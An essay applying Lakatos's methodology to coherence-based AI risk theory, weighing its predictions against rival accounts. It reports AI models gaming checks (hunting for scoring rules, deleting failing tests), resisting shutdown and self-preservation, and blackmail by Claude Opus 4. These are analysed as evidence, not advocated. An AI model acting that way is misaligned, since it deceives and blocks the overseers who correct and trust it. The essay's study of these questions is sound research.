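A believer in the coherence argument and a sceptic can both explain why OpenAI's agents went looking for the scoring rules. The believer says that an agent with almost any goal does better if it knows how people will judge it. The sceptic says that training had rewarded these agents for high scores, so they tried to get another. Economists often had two explanations for the same fact too, and Lakatos's answer was to compare what each side had predicted beforehand. Doing this for AI requires a clear statement of what the coherence theory assumes.

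### The theory as a research programme

No proponent of coherence-based AI theory seems to have set it out in Lakatos's terms. The claims below come from Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Grace, but sorting them into a core, a belt and a heuristic is a reconstruction, and they might sort them differently. A plausible hard core has three propositions:

1. Capable AI systems have preferences about what happens in the world, and act on them.
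2. A system whose choices don't maximise expected utility wastes some of what it values.
3. The more capable a system is, the less of this waste remains.

Thornley disputes the claim about waste, but a hard core can contain disputed claims. Self-preservation is not in the hard core, because it follows only if the system has a suitable goal. Assumptions about goals belong in the protective belt, along with those about how waste disappears, how capable a system must be, and whether preferences concern single moments or whole histories. The belt also contains an exemption for countermeasures, since *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

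In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested an exercise that comes close to a positive heuristic. The researcher takes an agent whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility theory, works out how to drain its money or what free money it would turn down, and repeats this a few dozen times. A researcher trained this way will respond to an incoherent system by looking for the loss and asking what would remove it.

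The same dialogue records a revision of the belt. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about AI systems that improve themselves. Developers then got powerful systems in a duller way, by training large networks on a great deal of hardware. Yudkowsky said his argument was still correct about self-improvement, but something else had happened first. He compared this to a start-up that worries about serving a million users and fails because it can't hire programmers. Ngo replied that people who make such arguments assume, without saying so, that nothing else will make the arguments much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state that premise. Lakatos would allow the revision if the new version, in which training replaces the self-modification in Omohundro's argument, predicted something new.

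The theory has at least three rivals. On Simon's account of bounded rationality, systems follow rules that work well enough in the situations they were trained for, and keep any inconsistency that does little harm. On the imitation account, language models reproduce what people write, including people's systematic mistakes. On the "hot mess" account, the failures of capable systems vary from one attempt to the next, especially on long tasks. These accounts are less developed than the theory, and more than one could be true of the same model. For example, a model might imitate people in conversation and follow trained habits when it writes code.

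### Earlier verdicts on alignment theory

People have already used the philosophy of science, usually Kuhn's, to judge alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what we intend. Many call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet share a theory or a list of problems worth solving, and some think it must reach Kuhn's stage of normal science before anyone can solve the alignment problem. Others doubt that Kuhn's scheme has much support beyond his own case studies, and point out that researchers had no capable artificial agents to study until recently.

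Kuhn also listed values that scientists use to choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to make these checkable, for instance by requiring quantified support for claims and by attacking results that only look fruitful. It also adds another value, the safety margin under worst-case uncertainty. Coherence-based theory does well on simplicity and scope, but its accuracy is disputed. The added value could justify preparing for what the theory predicts even if the theory is probably wrong, but it isn't evidence that the theory is right.

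One LessWrong essay does use Lakatos, arguing that the endless disagreement about what "artificial general intelligence" means is a symptom of a degenerating programme, because the definition keeps shifting to match whatever current systems do. The essay concerns an engineering goal rather than a theory of agents, but the same worry applies to "sufficiently advanced" in the coherence argument. If a defender can raise the threshold for "advanced" whenever a capable system turns out to be incoherent, no system can count against the argument.

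Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the harshest judgement in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They called the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closer to theology than to science. That 2025 book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that current training methods will produce systems with alien goals. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the dispute, because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Part of their criticism is Popper's complaint that nothing could refute the theory. Lakatos would not have minded supporters protecting a theory from refutation, but he would have recognised another of their complaints. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then said each time that their theory had been compatible with these developments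 all along.

The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence for "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues answered that all six are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person, and so fit a theory of "human drives" better. They have a point, but their own theory is just as hard to refute, because people have written about nearly every kind of wrongdoing and almost anything harmful that a language model does will have a human precedent. Alienness is also not part of the hard core above. A system could pursue its goals coherently or badly whether those goals were human or alien.

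*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) proposes adding a neutral third category to Lakatos's two verdicts, for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. The category may suit theories about machines that nobody has built, if their supporters can't yet test them and are not just explaining away failures.

### A request for one good prediction

Ngo came closest to a Lakatosian appraisal of the core itself, although he didn't use Lakatos's terms. He asked Yudkowsky how far the predictive successes of economics were evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because humans had been "trained" by evolution to run around the savanna but also went to the moon. Ngo said he wanted successful predictions that someone had made with the theory.

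Yudkowsky answered that there are few of these, because the theory's deep predictions coincide with things people already know. His example was evolutionary psychology's prediction that humans will enjoy sex, which people dismiss as common sense although no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it. He added that our only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, are both familiar. Ngo thought this made it even more surprising that nobody had used such a powerful theory to learn something new about either.

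Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. But a fact favours a theory over its rival only if the rival makes that fact less likely, and Simon's theory doesn't clearly make the moon landing less likely. Simon could explain the landing as the work of a large organisation that split the problem into manageable parts, followed checklists and tested everything repeatedly, none of which required its engineers to have complete preferences over lotteries.

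A commenter on the dialogue offered a better candidate. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, and a cell that did both at once would waste energy. The commenter said utility theory implies, more generally, that at any given time we can assign a value to each chemical in the cell so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose products are worth less than its ingredients. If biologists found an exception, he expected them to discover some unnoticed benefit, and he said that finding none would count heavily against the theory. This is a respectable way to protect a theory, like supposing an unseen planet and saying where to look for it. But he knew of no results either way, and a success would show that bacteria are coherent without showing that coherence increases with capability, which is the claim that matters for AI.

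### Three predictions appraised

The theory's proponents did write down predictions about AI systems before anyone could test them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) records that he presented his drives at a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008, and links to a paper posted in November 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT's release.

| | Self-preservation | Coherence rises with capability | Capable systems avoid exploitation |
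|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2007 (Omohundro) | 2007 for systems that rewrite themselves (Omohundro); 2021 for trained networks (Yudkowsky) | 2007 (Omohundro); 2017 in more detail (Yudkowsky) |
| Does it follow from the core? | Only with a goal that shutdown would frustrate, and no effective countermeasure | Almost directly, once we choose a measure of coherence | Yes, but an agent can also avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility |
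| What people already knew | Animals avoid death, and computers in fiction resist disconnection | Experienced traders choose more consistently than beginners | People often stop reversing their preferences after losing money |
| What the rivals imply | Imitation: sometimes, as in fiction. Bounded rationality: where it helps with a trained task. Hot mess: erratically. | Imitation: yes, where people's own judgements are orderly. Bounded rationality: in familiar tasks. Hot mess: not in general. | Imitation: about as well as people do. Bounded rationality: where losses are frequent and visible. Hot mess: unreliably. |
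| Sense of novelty | Unknown in real AI systems, and not used in building the theory. Imitation also gives reason to expect it. | Unknown in trained networks, and not used in building the theory. Only the hot mess account gives reason to doubt it. | None clearly. The theory starts from the assumption that capable agents avoid such losses. |

The prediction of self-preservation looks better when compared with other views from its own time. In 2007 most people thought a program would do what its programmers wrote, and that view gave no reason to expect a program to resist being switched off. The explanation of blackmail as imitation came later, when language models and their behaviour were already familiar. But experiments have only partly confirmed the prediction, since clearer instructions stopped some models from interfering with shutdown. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also allows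 for exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

In Yudkowsky's version of the second prediction, a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to attach weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and multiply those weights to decide how to use limited resources. The orderly utilities that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models are the kind of result he described, although answers to survey questions reveal little about how a model divides its resources. The variable errors that Hägele and colleagues found on long tasks fit his prediction less well.

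To separate coherence from imitation, researchers need a task on which people are reliably incoherent, such as Allais's choices. If larger models mainly imitate people better, they should reproduce the human pattern more faithfully when the prizes are new. If capability brings coherence, the pattern should fade, even in models trained on a great deal of human writing and given no training in decision theory. A fading pattern would be novel in all three senses, but there is still little evidence on whether it occurs.

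The record on exploitation is the weakest. All fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested gave probabilities that a bettor could exploit, though the models had no information about their losses. The theory's supporters can reasonably blame the test. They can also say these models are not advanced enough, but that excuse would need an independent measure of "advanced enough".

### How little a correct prediction can prove

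The likelihood ratio in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* makes it possible to put a number on how much a success matters. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model interferes with its own shutdown in a test. Let the coherence theory give this a probability of 0.9 and the imitation account a probability of 0.75. The ratio is

0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2

A fair-minded observer who thought imitation four times as likely as coherence would have given coherence a 20% probability, ignoring other theories. The coherence theory's prediction sounded risky and came true, but it only raised the odds from 1:4 to 1.2:4, or a probability of 23%.

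The figure of 0.9 also assumes that shutdown would frustrate the model's goal. If half the goals a coherent model might have include obeying its operators, and a model with such a goal interferes only 10% of the time, the overall probability of interference under the theory is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5. The ratio falls to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, and the same event now lowers the observer's confidence in coherence from 20% to 14%. Until the theory's supporters say which goals they expect, we can't tell whether an act of sabotage supports the theory.

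A more exact prediction would help. Northcott notes that economists can find many explanations for a rise in the dollar partly because they need only explain why it rose, not by how much. "The model resisted shutdown" is just as loose. Suppose researchers train a model to solve as many problems as possible. It has solved ten when it is warned of a shutdown, and interfering gives it a 50% chance of finishing the rest and a 50% chance of losing credit for everything. With n problems left, interfering is worth ½(10 + n) and complying is worth 10, so a maximiser should interfere only if more than ten remain. A model acting out a familiar story has no reason to switch at that point. If the switch has a probability of 0.6 under coherence and 0.1 under imitation, the likelihood ratio is 6, and seeing the switch would raise the observer's probability of coherence from 20% to 60%.

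### What the two theories have in common

Economists could always explain a choice that didn't fit their theory by saying that the person's tastes had changed, and Shah's twitching robot shows that a utility function can also fit any behaviour of a machine. Yudkowsky's theory was defended in a similar way in the dialogue. When Ngo mentioned the instinct not to kill, which people often follow without thinking of it as a means to anything, Yudkowsky replied that this was a defect in people's awareness of their own goal-directed structure, "not a departure from consequentialist structure". He may be right, but if a person who consciously pursues a goal and a person who refuses to think in terms of goals both confirm the theory, neither is much evidence for it. Yudkowsky's claim that people want some things more than others is about as hard to refute as the economist's claim that people maximise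 utility.

Supporters of both theories have also protected the core by limiting what the theory is about. Machlup said that the firm in price theory was never meant to be General Motors. In *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, a defender of the AI theory says that critics who point to present models "miss the point", and asks them to show instead that a generally intelligent agent could act on the world without being the dangerous kind. The request is legitimate because an argument about future systems can be sound whatever chatbots do. But if present models are too weak for their friendliness to count against the theory, it is hard to see how Claude's blackmail can count much in its favour. Yudkowsky and Soares fairly called language models "noisy sources of evidence", but the noise affects the alarming results too.

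Arguments about who predicted what are hard to settle afterwards. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one person recalled thinking that Yudkowsky's institute expected a system to improve itself within days or months, before anyone saw anything comparable. The commenter said people now described this as only a possibility they hadn't ruled out. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky had been openly undecided about speed in his 2008 paper on AI risk. Both memories may be accurate, since a writer can stress a scenario for years without assigning it a probability.

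Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about what an observation proved. Yudkowsky had claimed in 2022 that nobody knew how to make a trained system care about things in the world instead of its own inputs. Earlier coding models sometimes deleted the tests they were supposed to pass, and newer ones do so less often. One commenter took this as evidence that developers can make systems care about the real task. They considered whether developers had only changed which appearances the systems seek, but saw no reason to think so. Another replied that we don't know what present systems' preferences are about, and that developers have no reliable way to choose them. Economists also had trouble agreeing on what managers' answers to questionnaires proved, because the answers could be evidence about the firm or only about what managers say.

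### What markets reward and what training rewards

Both theories also rely on selection. Competition is supposed to remove wasteful firms, and training is supposed to remove an AI's wasteful habits. Training has an advantage over Alchian's market, because improvement doesn't depend on someone stumbling on a better method. Most developers use gradient descent, which calculates whether a small change to each of a network's parameters would raise or lower the score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve it.

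In a market, the bakers who each make 4,000 cakes and sell them at their average cost of £6.25 carry on until one of them tries a smaller batch. A learner that followed the slope of profit would start cutting output immediately, because the last cake costs £8 to make and sells for £6.25, and it would stop at about 3,100. Gradient descent can still settle on a method that every small change makes worse, even if a very different method would be better, but it pushes towards better methods much more actively than bankruptcy does.

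However, a firm's profit adds up everything it does, while developers usually score each of an AI agent's tasks separately. If one department of a firm sells machines cheaply and another buys them back at a higher price, the firm's profit falls. But if an assistant values a blue coat at $50 in one session and $35 in another, both answers may earn full marks, and nothing in training reconciles them. Training can therefore remove waste within a task very efficiently while leaving contradictions between tasks in place. As developers train agents on longer tasks, more of these contradictions will affect the score, and the pressure towards coherence should grow.

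A score can also reward the wrong thing. For example, deleting a failed test removes the failure without fixing its cause. A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses the term "whac-a-mole misalignment" for the trouble that might result when developers repeatedly modify a system and keep the versions that look aligned by a fixed and unreliable measure. The post's author doesn't think this process always ends badly, but considers it a key reason why aligning powerful systems could be hard.

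Some invented numbers show how the risk could build up. Suppose each update has a 20% chance of introducing a dangerous flaw, and the developers' test detects 90% of such flaws but always misses the rest. The developers redo any update that fails. Of every 100 attempts, 80 are sound and 2 have a flaw that the test misses, so an accepted update is dangerous with probability 2/82, or 2.4%. If the updates are independent, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of the first thirty accepted updates is dangerous. But a flaw that survives testing need not make the system a maximiser of anything. The appeal to selection supports the worry that training will produce unwanted behaviour better than it supports the claim that the behaviour will be coherent.

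Barnett and colleagues think that the comparison with biological evolution exaggerates how unpredictable training is. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts the whole network. They compare training to upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to match its training more closely than human behaviour matches what evolution selected for. The argument doesn't help where two motives lead to the same behaviour throughout training, because both motives get the same score. It also weakens the case for inevitable coherence, because developers with such fine control could train a system to have gaps in its preferences and keep them.

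### Where the cases differ

Economists could not redesign the people they studied, and Allais's choices, an anomaly in 1952, remain one today. An AI developer who finds an anomaly can try to remove it from the next version, and often has a reason to. Grace imagines a user who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they have wasted money, so the user will want the AI changed even if the AI is content. People's continued incoherence is therefore weak evidence that commercial AI systems will stay incoherent.

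Retraining also makes the theory's predictions harder to judge. Developers may read about self-preservation, train their models to accept shutdown, and so make the prediction false. Northcott mentions this problem in economics, where a model can change the behavior of the people it describes. In AI, the influence can be deliberate and fast. If a warning leads developers to fix a problem, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence against the warning. But the theory's supporters can count a well-behaved model as repaired only if they can point to an earlier version that misbehaved or to the training that made the difference.

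In another respect, AI theory is easier to test than economics was. Its central claim is about how behaviour changes with capability, and economists could not make the same person ten times as capable and repeat the experiment. AI researchers can compare small and large models from one family, or train two models that differ only in what earns a reward. They can also erase a model's memory of a test and then repeat the test. In 2021 Yudkowsky could reasonably say that he had only two major examples to learn from. By 2026 there were hundreds of language models, and although none may be the kind of system he worries about, there are enough of them to look for the trend his theory predicts.

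Some of the theory's claims are about systems that don't exist yet. Barnett and colleagues think that a theory of current training methods should make testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They don't ask for proof from a superintelligence itself, which would be unreasonable. A commenter on their essay replied that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument is still evidence. Both views can be right. If nothing about present systems bears on the theory, confidence in it has to rest entirely on its premises, and philosophers have found serious gaps in those.

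Waiting for better evidence about AI carries a risk that Latsis didn't face, since misjudging monopolistic competition put nobody in danger. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, notes that governments had accumulated about 64,000 nuclear warheads by 1986 without properly understanding what using them might do, and argues for understanding the risks of a technology before people deploy it widely. A theory with a poor record of prediction may still be one of the few available guides to a new danger. Its supporters may also intend some of it as advice, for example that a designer should avoid building agents that can lose money through a cycle of trades, and Lakatos's tests for novel facts don't apply to advice.

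Most of the economists and philosophers who applied those tests had given them up by the time they left Capri. Anyone who calls coherence-based AI theory degenerating therefore has to explain why that verdict should count for AI when most of those who applied it to economics stopped trusting it. Mäki thinks that philosophers made progress by widening what they appraise, from single hypotheses to research programmes and then to the institutions in which scientists work. For AI, this would mean asking who pays for the experiments and who chooses the scenarios. Companies run many of the experiments on their own models, and safety groups design others to find out whether a particular danger is possible. Such experiments can show that models sometimes blackmail people, but they give a poor estimate of how often models would do so in ordinary use, just as experiments built around Allais's lotteries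 exaggerated how often people violate expected utility theory.
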